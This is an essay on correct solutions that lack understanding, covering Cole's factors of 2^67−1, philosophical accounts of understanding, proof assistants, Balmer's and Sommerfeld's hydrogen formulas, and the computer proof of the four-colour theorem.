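# Solutions without understanding: computer proofs, blind search and AI-found results

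## Solving a problem, checking a solution and understanding it

People in mathematics, science and engineering sometimes have a correct solution that none of them can explain. Someone may have guessed it, a computer may have found it by testing millions of candidates, or a hundred people may have written an argument so long that each of them knows only a part. In an early example from 1885, the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer fitted a formula to the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, long before physicists could explain why it worked. AI systems that write mathematical proofs have recently produced more examples. These cases raise practical questions about how to check a solution that nobody understands and how far to rely on it. They also raise the philosophical question of whether a breakthrough, meaning a correct new solution to a problem that had resisted earlier attempts, requires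 understanding.

Finding a solution, checking it and understanding it are easy to confuse. An arithmetic example from 1903 helps to distinguish them.

### Cole's factors

In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave the two prime factors of a 21-digit number:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed in the seventeenth century that this number was prime. According to PrimePages' *193707721* (2005), Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, but without finding its factors. Cole wrote more cautiously that Lucas's calculations "indicate" this. Lucas's method tests whether a number is prime but does not help find its factors, so for 27 years mathematicians had good reason to think the number was composite without knowing what divided it.

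Checking Cole's answer takes one long multiplication, nine digits by twelve. Mathematicians call the pair of factors a certificate, meaning data that let a checker confirm a solution without knowing how anyone found it. The Mathematical Association of America repeats a well-known story in which Cole presented the result to a meeting in silence. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on the board, then multiplied the two factors next to it and got the same number. Asked in 1911 how long the factors had taken him, he supposedly answered "three years of Sundays". The story goes back to the mathematician E. T. Bell, and an unfinished web essay, *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903*, leaves open how much of it to believe.

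Cole's paper describes the search, which was much harder than the check. He first collected quadratic remainders, which are the numbers left over when perfect squares are divided by 2^67 − 1. Each one rules out about half of the candidate factors, so 24 of them cut sixteen million candidates down to one or two. Cole also knew that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 when divided by 1608. He searched the first sixteen million whole numbers this way and found no factor, because the smaller factor is above 193 million.

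He then changed tack. If a number is a product u × v, it is also a difference of two squares, x² − y², where x is half the sum of u and v and y is half their difference. Cole looked for x instead of for the factors, because each quadratic remainder leaves only about a quarter of the possible values of x standing. One combination of conditions confined x to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760n + 1,160,932,384. Sifting with five more primes left n = 287, and a few further tests told him that he was close. That value gives

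2^67 − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783²

and the difference and the sum of those two large numbers are the factors.

Somebody who checks Cole's factors by multiplying them doesn't learn how he found them, and the factors would be just as correct if he had dreamt them. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the standard terms for this distinction. The *context of discovery* covers how a person came upon an idea, including lucky guesses and dead ends, and the *context of justification* covers the grounds for accepting it. If the two are separate, a guess that passes a good check is no less justified than the result of three years' careful work.

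It isn't obvious what there is to understand about this result. Number theorists can explain part of it. If a prime p divides 2^67 − 1, then the remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on after division by p repeat every 67 steps. By Fermat's little theorem, the length of this cycle divides p − 1, so p must be one more than a multiple of 67. The factor 193,707,721 is 67 × 2,891,160 + 1. This explains why most numbers cannot be factors, but not why this particular one is, and perhaps there is no better reason than the multiplication itself.

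### What understanding adds to knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and who may know a lot but understand very little. Much of the philosophical work on understanding is about what this student lacks. The entry distinguishes understanding *that* something is so, which is close to plain knowledge, from understanding *why* it is so and from understanding a whole subject. Only the last two matter much here. Most philosophers think that understanding why requires getting the facts right. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down, even if their explanation is coherent.

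A common answer is that the student lacks connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that a person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about rain, but to understand why a coffee cup spilled, she has to connect the spill to something else, such as the knee that jostled the table. These connections are mostly relations of dependence, and grasping one means being able to tell what would have happened if things had been different. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

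The philosopher Alison Hills turned this thought into an account of understanding as "cognitive control". Suppose a friend tells someone that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. He may believe every word and still have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. What he lacks, on Hills's view, is a set of abilities:

- to follow an explanation that someone else gives, and to give one in his own words
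- to draw the conclusion from the reason, and to supply the reason when he has only the conclusion
- to do the same in a case that is similar but not identical

The last of these does most of the work, because memory alone can carry a person through the others. Consider someone who has checked Cole's product. Ask her to factor 2^71 − 1 and she is no better placed than before, whereas Cole would have known how to begin. (What Cole has and she lacks is an understanding of the *method*. Neither of them may have much understanding of why these two factors are the right ones.)

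Some philosophers do not accept that these abilities are special. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, agrees that a person who understands why something is so can construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions. But she argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of abilities, so understanding is not a practical skill like riding a bicycle. Kareem Khalifa likewise finds nothing unusual in them. This dispute about what understanding is matters less than one might expect when judging who understood what, because both sides would look for the same evidence, namely whether the person can explain the result and reason with it.

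Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can come from luck, and this matters more for solutions that began as guesses. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every false statement in a bad history book into a true one. He thinks she could still come to understand the history, because what counts is how she fits the pieces together. Duncan Pritchard objects that she needs to get her grasp in the right kind of way. The objection has force when someone's grasp depends entirely on luck, but much less when she guesses a formula and later works out why it holds, because her grasp then depends on that reasoning.

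### Two proofs of one theorem

Mathematics is a good place to test these accounts, because a proof is supposed to settle whether a statement is true, and mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of theorems that they already have. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes this habit as evidence that they want something from a proof besides the truth of its conclusion. (The mathematician William Thurston, whom he quotes, thought that this something was human understanding.)

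One of Avigad's examples starts from an observation by the ancient mathematician Diophantus. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is a sum of two squares as well, and in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². The same holds in general. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. High-school algebra is enough to prove it, because multiplying everything out confirms that

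(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every step is correct, and yet the proof, Avigad says, leaves the result mysterious. Where did the right-hand side come from?

The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. A correct calculation that uses only addition and multiplication stays correct if i and −i are swapped throughout. Multiplying a + bi by its swapped partner, a − bi, gives a² + b², called the norm of a + bi. Because swapping preserves multiplication, the norm of a product equals the product of the norms, which is the theorem.

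This proof also explains why 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways. The norm of 2 + i is 5, and the norms of 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i are both 13. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². Multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, so 65 is also 8² + 1².

A reader can verify the first proof line by line and still feel that she has missed something. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who says that most people want to see why the steps come in the order they do, as well as that each one is valid. Avigad concludes that understanding a proof involves seeing how somebody could have discovered it. This complicates Reichenbach's division, because one can justify a theorem while ignoring how anyone found it, but apparently can't fully understand its proof that way. The route to discovery only has to be plausible, even if the author actually found the proof by chance.

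Avigad concludes from examples like this that understanding a piece of mathematics means having the abilities that let one reason with it successfully. For a proof, these include the ability to justify each inference and to find that proof and others like it. He also cares about the representations and procedures that produce the performance, so he does not reduce understanding to a good score on some test. But he thinks a theory of understanding can describe the abilities without specifying whether a student, a computer program, a neural network or a community of mathematicians carries them out, so his definition does not rule out machines.

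Avigad and Hills differ in scope and detail, but they agree on enough to give a working definition. A person understands a solution if she can explain why it works, tell what would change if its parts changed, and use its idea elsewhere. Each of these abilities comes in degrees.

### Two senses of insight

When people call a solution insightful, the insight they mean may be the step that makes the solution work, such as Cole's switch from searching for factors to searching for x. They may also mean the moment when a person sees that step and why it works.

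"Insight" can mean the step that makes a solution work or someone's grasp of why that step works. In mathematics the two usually occur together, but a person or program trying steps at random may find the decisive one without anyone understanding it. Anyone who says that a breakthrough "must have taken insight" should therefore say which sense they mean. In the first sense the claim is close to trivial, since every solution has some step that makes it work. In the second it is a claim about somebody's mind and needs evidence.

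A feeling of sudden clarity is poor evidence of understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they have it badly wrong.

### Who might understand

The question "Does anyone understand this solution?" is too vague to answer. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend naming both the system that supposedly understands and what it understands. For solutions to hard problems, five parties are worth asking about.

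| Party | Part in the solution | In Cole's case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the method | Works out the procedure that the finder uses | Several mathematicians over five centuries, Cole among them |
| Finder | Produces the solution | Cole |
| Checker | Establishes that it is correct | Anyone who multiplies the factors |
| User | Relies on it for some other purpose | Someone compiling a table of primes |
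| Wider community | Simplifies it, explains it and connects it with other work | Later number theorists |

One person can fill several of these roles, and a party can do its job with an incomplete understanding, as the designers in Cole's case did. *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903* traces the trick with squares to the Indian mathematician Nārāyaṇa in 1356 and to Fermat in 1643. Cole took his way of collecting remainders from Paul Seelhoff, a German schoolteacher whose papers of the 1880s contained many errors and never stated the method clearly. Cole himself added the rule that eliminates three quarters of the values. Maurice Kraitchik then explained the ideas properly between 1911 and 1952, and through him they reached the factoring programs now in use. The community's understanding of the method therefore kept improving for decades after the answer was published.

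If a reliable person tells the user the factors, she knows them, but it is doubtful whether she can gain understanding in the same way. Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. There are exceptions, such as when the word "traffic" explains why a friend is late, but they work because the hearer already knows how traffic delays people. The user of a difficult proof usually lacks comparable background knowledge.

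Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other applies the equation from Newton's physics, ignoring air resistance. On one test the table scores 83% and the equation 76%. A scientist who judges understanding by the test score will favour the table, while one who cares about what is inside the program will favour the equation, because it represents how distance depends on time. More thorough testing can also favour the equation, since the table gives no answer for times it doesn't list. The example suggests that one correct answer, or even a run of them, is weak evidence that a machine understands. Performance on new and altered problems is better evidence, though some philosophers would also ask how the system acquired its abilities or whether it has conscious experience.

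Chen and colleagues also allow that a group might understand something that no single member does. They claim only that one can sensibly ask whether "the scientific community" understands something, not that such group understanding ever occurs. This possibility makes it harder than it looks to conclude that nobody understands a result.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Cole's result was easy to check by multiplication. Most theorems have no such quick check, and traditionally a person had to follow the whole argument. A proof assistant is software that does this checking, and the best known are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

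The user first writes the theorem as a formal statement, in a language so exact that each symbol has one fixed meaning. She then writes a formal proof, or has a program write it. The theorem about sums of two squares looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem two_squares (a b c d : ℤ) :
    ∃ e f : ℤ, (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2) = e^2 + f^2 :=
  ⟨a*c - b*d, a*d + b*c, by ring⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that for any whole numbers a, b, c and d there exist whole numbers e and f that make the equation true. The last line is the proof, which specifies e and f and then calls `ring`, a helper program that does routine algebra. The helper expands the equation into a long chain of small inferences that the user never needs to see.

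Finally, a small program called the kernel checks that chain. It contains little besides the basic rules of the logic, and it tests whether each inference follows by one of them. If a single inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Helper programs can be large and full of mistakes, and an AI system may have written the proof by a process that nobody can follow, but neither affects the result, because the kernel checks every step of the finished chain. Mathematicians who use proof assistants want the kernel to be small because they have to trust it, and people can inspect a small program closely.

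Formalisation means rewriting an ordinary proof in a language that a computer can check. Formalising a hard theorem used to take people months or years. AI systems now do some of this work, a process called autoformalisation. The proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant, so people still have to check that.

Avigad suggests that mathematicians become confident in an ordinary proof by understanding it rather than by checking every inference formally, since the full chain would be far too long and a single slip would ruin it. With a proof assistant, they can be confident without understanding the proof. The Lean proof above is the high-school algebra that Avigad finds mysterious, and the kernel accepts it without any mention of i.

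## Right formulas reached by guesswork: Balmer and Sommerfeld

A proof assistant checks whether one statement follows from others, whereas physicists check a formula against measurements. A formula can pass that check even if the person who wrote it doesn't know why it works or has the wrong explanation. Balmer's formula for the light from hydrogen is a famous example of the first case, and Sommerfeld's, about thirty years later, is a famous example of the second.

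### Four wavelengths and one number

Glowing hydrogen emits light at a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as coloured lines through a prism. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström measured four of them very accurately. According to MacTutor, Johann Balmer taught mathematics at a girls' school in Basel and first published on the subject at 60. He looked for one number that stood in a simple ratio to all four wavelengths. His *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885) gives this number as h = 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Multiplying h by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 gives the four wavelengths.

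The fractions look unrelated until one rewrites 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is smaller than its numerator by 4. So for the wavelength λ,

λ = h · m² / (m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6

For m = 3 this is 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562.08 ångströms, and Ångström measured 6562.10.

| m | Fraction | Balmer's formula (Å) | Ångström's measurement (Å) |
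|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
| 4 | 16/12 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 |
| 6 | 36/32 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 |

The largest error is about one part in 40,000. Balmer could have tuned h to fit any single line, so the agreement of the other three is some evidence for the formula, though weaker because he chose the fractions after seeing the data.

The next value, m = 7, predicts a line at 3969.65 ångströms. Balmer knew of no line there, and he supposed that either the conditions did not favour it or his formula did not hold in general. Professor Hagenbach, who had encouraged him to take up the problem, then told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured more hydrogen lines, some of them in the light of white stars. The formula matched five of these to within three ångströms. Balmer then listed wavelengths up to m = 17 and noted that the lines should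 crowd together towards 3645.6 ångströms without passing it.

### What Bohr's explanation added

Balmer died in 1898, fifteen years before anyone could say why his formula worked. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, each with its own energy. The atom emits light when the electron drops from orbit m to a lower orbit n, and the frequency of the light is

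ν = N (1/n² − 1/m²)

Balmer's lines come from electrons dropping to n = 2. Physicists had measured the constant N, but Bohr calculated it from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, the basic constant of quantum theory. *How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913-1916)* (Eckert, 2013) quotes a letter in which the Munich physicist Arnold Sommerfeld told Bohr that he was sceptical of atomic models but considered the calculation of this constant "undoubtedly a great feat".

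Bohr's formula also shows a mistake in Balmer's paper. Balmer correctly suspected that the 4 in his denominator was n², with n = 2, but he kept h the same for every n. In Bohr's formula the number in front is proportional to n², so Balmer's h is correct only for n = 2. For the drop from 4 to 3, Balmer's version gives about 8,333 ångströms, while Bohr's gives the correct value of about 18,750. Balmer knew that nobody had seen the lines he expected for n = 3, and he attributed this to temperature and pressure. He had no way of telling which parts of his formula would change with n. Correcting the mistake took only more fitting, not a theory, since other physicists followed Balmer with similar formulas for the other series, according to the Linda Hall Library.

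Helium is a better example of what the explanation added. Astronomers and physicists had observed some lines that seemed to belong to hydrogen but fitted the formula only with half-integers. Bohr showed that whole numbers would work if N were four times as large, as his model required for helium that has lost one of its two electrons. In 1914 Alfred Fowler, who had observed some of these lines himself, agreed that they came from helium.

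### Sommerfeld's formula

A good enough instrument shows that Balmer's lines are groups of lines very close together. Albert Michelson found in 1887 that the red line at 6562 ångströms is a pair. Physicists call this splitting fine structure, and Bohr's circular orbits did not account for it.

Sommerfeld changed the model in two ways. He allowed elliptical orbits as well as circles, and he labelled each with two whole numbers, k for its angular momentum and r for its in-and-out motion. Bohr's n is their sum. For n = 2 there is one circle (k = 2) and one ellipse (k = 1), and in ordinary mechanics they have the same energy. He then brought in relativity. An electron on an ellipse moves fastest near the nucleus, and in relativity its mass increases with its speed, so the ellipse slowly turns and the two energies come apart. The energy that holds the electron in the atom is proportional to

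(1/n²) · [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

where α is about 1/137. With n = 2, the two levels differ by α²/4, or about 13 parts in a million. This is an approximation to Sommerfeld's full formula, which gives the electron's total energy as

E = Mc² / √(1 + α²/(r + √(k² − α²))²)

with M the electron's mass and c the speed of light.

Twelve years later Paul Dirac published a relativistic equation for the electron. It has no orbits, but it includes spin, an angular momentum that the electron has even at rest. Textbooks now give the interaction of spin with the electron's motion as the cause of the fine structure. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, recounts that C. G. Darwin and W. Gordon solved Dirac's equation exactly for hydrogen in 1928 and got Sommerfeld's formula again, except that k becomes j + ½, where j is the total angular momentum, including spin. Since j can be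 ½, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, j + ½ takes the same whole-number values as k.

Erwin Schrödinger had tried a relativistic wave equation without spin, then withdrew his paper on it. The equation resembles Dirac's theory far more than Sommerfeld's ellipses do, but its energy formula has half-integers where whole numbers should be. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) gives the resulting splitting for n = 2 as 8/3 times the measured one.

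### Why two different theories gave the same energies

Most physicists who have commented on the agreement regard it as luck. Ralph Kronig thought it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics", and Werner Heisenberg wondered whether it was a miracle. The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld ignored both wave mechanics and spin, and the two errors happen to cancel. Schrödinger's failure fits this, because he corrected one error and got a worse answer. Keppeler's *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations* supports the explanation with a calculation in an approximation between classical and quantum mechanics. There, the wave nature of the electron adds ½ to Sommerfeld's whole numbers. Spin contributes an amount of the same size, and in hydrogen the two effects combine to give whole numbers again.

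*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes a clearer case of errors cancelling. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls and calculated, to within a factor of two, how a metal's ability to conduct heat relates to its ability to conduct electricity. The answer depends on the electrons' heat capacity multiplied by the square of their speed. Drude's value for the heat capacity was about 100 times too large, and his value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small. Correcting only one of these errors would have made his prediction about 100 times worse.

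The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn denied in 1983 that Sommerfeld's success was blind luck, and attributed it to a symmetry that Sommerfeld's theory shares with Dirac's. He argued that wave mechanics by itself doesn't change the energies, so it can't introduce an error for spin to cancel. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, points out that Biedenharn showed this only for the non-relativistic theories, whereas the fine structure depends on relativity. Biedenharn's comparison of the two calculations is more convincing. Sommerfeld simplified his problem by moving to a rotating frame of reference in which the ellipse stops turning, and Biedenharn found a matching step in Dirac's calculation. That step makes the spin disappear, and in the classical limit it becomes Sommerfeld's.

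Suslov's mathematical explanation is that, for a class of problems including hydrogen, the approximate quantum rules give exactly the same energies as the full equation. Most of these problems have different symmetries, so he sides with Schrödinger and calls the agreement a coincidence. But his calculation for the fine structure starts from Dirac's equation, which already includes spin, so it doesn't explain why Sommerfeld got the right formula without spin.

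Philosophers became interested because of scientific realism, the view that successful theories succeed because they are at least roughly true. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle, and physicists themselves called Sommerfeld's success a miracle. In an earlier paper, *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers thought a realist explanation "almost certainly impossible", but by 2018 he had changed his mind. He now argued that realists only need the parts of a theory responsible for its success to be true, and that in Sommerfeld's theory the part responsible was the mathematical structure. The turning of the orbit plays the same role in that structure as spin does in Dirac's, and both result from making the mechanics relativistic. He replied to Keppeler that nobody can take spin out of Dirac's theory and measure the error that remains.

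Schrödinger's abandoned equation is awkward for this defence because it was also relativistic. Vickers says it was not properly relativistic. That may well be right, but then Sommerfeld was at least lucky that his way of adding relativity worked. Vickers also grants that nobody in 1916 could have cleanly separated the structure from the orbits. The two theories probably have more in common than the word "coincidence" suggests, but that was not why Sommerfeld believed his formula.

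### A theory that felt like understanding

Balmer knew he had no explanation. He wrote that only observation could determine whether the later lines would fit, and he described the search for similar numbers in other elements as "trials and guesses".

Sommerfeld was much more confident, and was sure of his orbits before he had the right formula. In *Die Feinstruktur der Wasserstoff- und der Wasserstoff-ähnlichen Linien*, Sommerfeld (1916) told the Bavarian Academy in January that the fine structure was direct evidence that his orbits had "reale Existenz" (real existence). At that point, his two calculations of the relativistic correction for a circular orbit disagreed, with one giving a coefficient of 5 and the other a coefficient of 1. He traced the difference to the two quantum conditions he had used, one for an orbit that closes and one for an orbit that slowly turns, and he regarded both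 values as suspect. The formula in his refined paper that July agrees with the coefficient of 1.

Sommerfeld did well on the previous section's test of abilities. He could explain the splitting, derive it, and say what would change in a different atom. He applied the same idea to the X-rays of heavy elements, where he expected the hydrogen pair to reappear on a larger scale, 37 million times larger for gold. But his explanation also had to be true, and only part of it was. Hess (2000), in *Perspective on "Zur quantentheorie der spektrallinien"*, credits him with correctly attributing the fine structure to relativity. It seems fair to say that he understood that much but was wrong about how it happens, since the electron does not travel round an ellipse.

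Sommerfeld's success also had a drawback. The energies alone do not determine which jumps between levels occur. Vickers reports that six versions of the theory from 1916 to 1926 used different rules for this, and none matched the observed lines perfectly. Most physicists remained satisfied with the theory. In January 1926 Bohr wrote that without so exact a match "we should not have been tempted to apply mechanics as crudely".

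### Luck, knowledge and understanding

In 1734 Bishop Berkeley complained that users of the new calculus reached correct results through two mistakes that cancelled out, arriving "though not at Science, yet at Truth". Most philosophers would agree with him that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. The standard example is a person who happens to look at a stopped clock when it shows the right time. She has a true belief and an ordinary reason for it, but she does not know the time.

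Duncan Pritchard distinguishes luck in finding evidence, which is compatible with knowledge, from luck in a belief's being true given that evidence, which rules out knowledge. Balmer's luck was mostly of the first kind. He may have been lucky to try the right fractions, but once Hagenbach had compared the formula with five more lines, its agreement with hydrogen was no accident. By the end of 1885 Balmer could reasonably claim to know that the lines follow this pattern, though he didn't understand why. His belief about n = 3 had no such support and was false.

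Sommerfeld's case is harder to judge. He had the same kind of evidence as Balmer where Friedrich Paschen's measurements confirmed the formula, but he relied on the orbits for lines that nobody had measured. If his errors merely cancelled, he was right by luck, like the person with the stopped clock, but he was less lucky if Vickers is right about the shared structure. So whether Sommerfeld *knew* his formula was right beyond the measured cases depends partly on a dispute about physics that began after his derivation.

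Kvanvig, who imagined the lucky misreader of a bad history book, is more tolerant of luck in understanding. Pritchard accepts only some kinds of luck. Suppose a man asks why his house burned down, and someone in a firefighter's costume guesses the right answer. Pritchard denies that the man understands, because the answer was right only by chance. If the man had instead asked a real firefighter in a street full of impostors, he would have been lucky in whom he asked, and Pritchard thinks he would then understand the fire even though he would not *know* its cause.

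Neither view credits Balmer with understanding why the lines fall where they do, because he had no explanation for them. Kvanvig's tolerance of luck doesn't help Sommerfeld either, because Sommerfeld's account of how the electron moves was false, whereas the imagined reader ends up with the true story. On Pritchard's view, a cancellation of errors would also count against Sommerfeld, because it would make his right answer a matter of luck. The two philosophers would disagree about someone who correctly guessed Dirac's explanation, but neither Balmer nor Sommerfeld did that.

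### Whether a guess counts as a breakthrough at the time

A solution counts as a breakthrough because it is new and correct, so later tests can show that a guess was a breakthrough but can't make it one. Balmer's formula was as accurate before he heard about the fifth line as afterwards, and Hagenbach's letter changed only what people could justifiably claim about it.

If someone published a thousand formulas and one was correct, that formula would solve the problem, although it would be of no use until someone tested it. One could still reasonably object to crediting its author with a breakthrough, since nobody, the author included, had any reason to pick it out. The same objection applies to computer programs that match formulas to numbers on a huge scale. Balmer deserves credit for more than a lucky draw because he offered one formula, with a definite prediction that could have failed.

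Whether a formula counts as a solution also depends on which problem it is supposed to solve. Balmer found the pattern in the hydrogen lines in 1885, and Sommerfeld found the energies behind the fine structure in 1916. Judging by every later test, both were breakthroughs when they were made. Neither man explained why hydrogen emits those wavelengths, though Sommerfeld, unlike Balmer, thought he had.

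## The four-colour theorem: a proof no one can read through

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. Unlike Balmer, who had no explanation for his one-line formula, they could explain in a magazine article why their method worked, but carrying it out took so much calculation that nobody could read the whole proof. It was the first proof of a famous theorem to depend on a computer, and people argued about whether it was a proof.

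The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface if countries with a common border must have different colours. Each country must be a single piece, and countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie, who had recently finished his studies in London, asked in 1852 whether four colours are always enough.

### Kempe's argument

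The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It had a mistake, but Appel and Haken say in their popular account that it contained most of the basic ideas of their own proof.

A map can be redrawn with a dot, or vertex, for each country and a line, or edge, joining each pair of countries that share a border. The task is then to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Extra edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, which are drawings in which every region, including the outside, is a triangle. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end there.

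Suppose a triangulation has V vertices, E edges and F triangles. Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2. Each triangle has three edges and each edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Multiplying Euler's formula by 6 and replacing 6F with 4E gives 6V − 2E = 12. The degrees add up to 2E, because every edge has two ends. Therefore

sum of (6 − degree) over all vertices = 6V − 2E = 12

Vertices of degree six add nothing to this sum, and vertices of higher degree subtract from it. Since the sum is positive, every triangulation has at least one vertex of degree five or less.

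Suppose that some triangulations need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Remove a vertex v of low degree. What is left is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. If v has three neighbours or fewer, at least one of the four colours is free for v, so four colours are enough for the whole triangulation, which is a contradiction.

If v has four neighbours, they may use all four colours. Suppose the northern neighbour is red, the eastern green, the southern blue and the western yellow. The northern neighbour and every vertex connected to it by a path of only red and blue vertices form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because all its neighbours outside the chain are green or yellow.

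- If the southern neighbour is not in the chain, the swap turns the northern one blue and leaves red free for v.
- If the southern neighbour is in the chain, a red and blue path connects north to south. Together with v it forms a closed loop, with east on one side and west on the other. A green and yellow chain that starts in the east cannot cross this loop to reach the west, so swapping green and yellow in that chain leaves green free for v.

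For a vertex with five neighbours, Kempe needed two colour swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the two swaps can interfere and leave neighbouring vertices with the same colour, and nobody found a simple way to repair the proof.

### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Later mathematicians replaced the single vertex of degree five with larger patches, called configurations, in which every vertex has a specified degree. A configuration is *reducible* if it cannot occur in a smallest triangulation that needs five colours. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every triangulation that might be this smallest one contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of the configurations, but none of them can occur in it.

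Mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable by a method called discharging. In 1904 Paul Wernicke found an early unavoidable set, made up of two configurations: two adjacent vertices of degree five, and a vertex of degree five adjacent to one of degree six. Suppose that a triangulation with no vertex of degree below five contains neither. Each vertex is given a charge of 6 minus its degree, and these charges add up to 12. A vertex of degree five starts with a charge of 1, and all its neighbours have degree seven or more. It gives one fifth to each of its five neighbours and is left with 0. A vertex of degree seven starts at −1, so it would need six neighbours of degree five to become positive, and two of them would have to be adjacent. A vertex of degree eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and vertices of higher degree end up with even lower charges. So no vertex has a positive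 charge, but the total is still 12, which is a contradiction. The set is therefore unavoidable.

Testing reducibility is more mechanical. George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a diamond of four vertices of degree five is reducible. The ring of six vertices around it can be coloured in 31 ways, not counting renamings of the colours. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 vertices has 199,291 colourings to check.

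### What people did and what the computers did

Heinrich Heesch, who invented discharging, had worked on the problem since the 1930s and expected to need about ten thousand configurations. In the 1960s his collaborator Karl Dürre wrote a program to test them for reducibility. According to the historian of mathematics Robin Wilson, Haken instead looked for the unavoidable set first. He and Appel avoided three features that seemed to prevent a configuration from being reducible, and left most of the testing until later.

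From late 1972 Appel and Haken used a computer to experiment with discharging as well, and changed the program every two weeks or so. They recalled that the program combined tricks they had given it into strategies cleverer than those they would have tried. So the computer had some part in finding the proof. But they worked out the final discharging procedure by hand, because rewriting the program would have taken too long.

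That procedure had 487 rules. With the help of Haken's daughter Dorothea, they applied it to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of vertices with positive charge. Computers took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. If testing a configuration took more than 90 minutes on one of their machines, they gave up on it and found others to replace it. They estimated that one person would need about five years to check the output for a single difficult configuration by hand.

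Accounts differ on how many configurations the first version of the proof had. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* gives the usual figure of 1,834, while Wilson gives 1,936. The version published in 1977 had 1,482, because Appel and Haken had removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one also on the list.

Much of the early distrust was about the machines. In Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the mathematician Ellen Gethner recalls people asking whether a power surge could have made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. But the known mistakes were mostly in the work done by hand. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages, most of them typing errors, and the last fifty took five days to repair. In the early 1980s a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, found another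 in the discharging, which took Haken two weeks to correct. None of these invalidated the proof, since a faulty configuration could be replaced with others.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had changed what mathematicians count as knowledge. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that one person can read and follow all of it. Appel and Haken's proof has a gap where the reducibility calculations should be, and mathematicians fill the gap with a report that a computer did them. As Duede and Davey reconstruct his argument, anyone who believes the theorem on these grounds needs an extra premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning cannot establish this premise, just as it cannot establish that a telescope works. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly from experience,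 and that mathematics had therefore become partly an empirical science.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon first proves many theorems in ways that others can follow. He then starts to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone to check, and his colleagues accept "Simon says" as a step in their own arguments. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians had better reasons to trust computers than to trust Simon, but that appealing to a computer had the same form as appealing to Simon.

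Paul Teller objected in 1980 that a proof does not have to be surveyable. Surveyability lets people check a proof, and a computer gives them another way to do so. This seems right about the word "proof", since a valid chain of inferences stays valid even when it is too long to read. But it does not answer Tymoczko's question about knowledge, because someone who has not followed the chain still needs a reason to believe it is valid.

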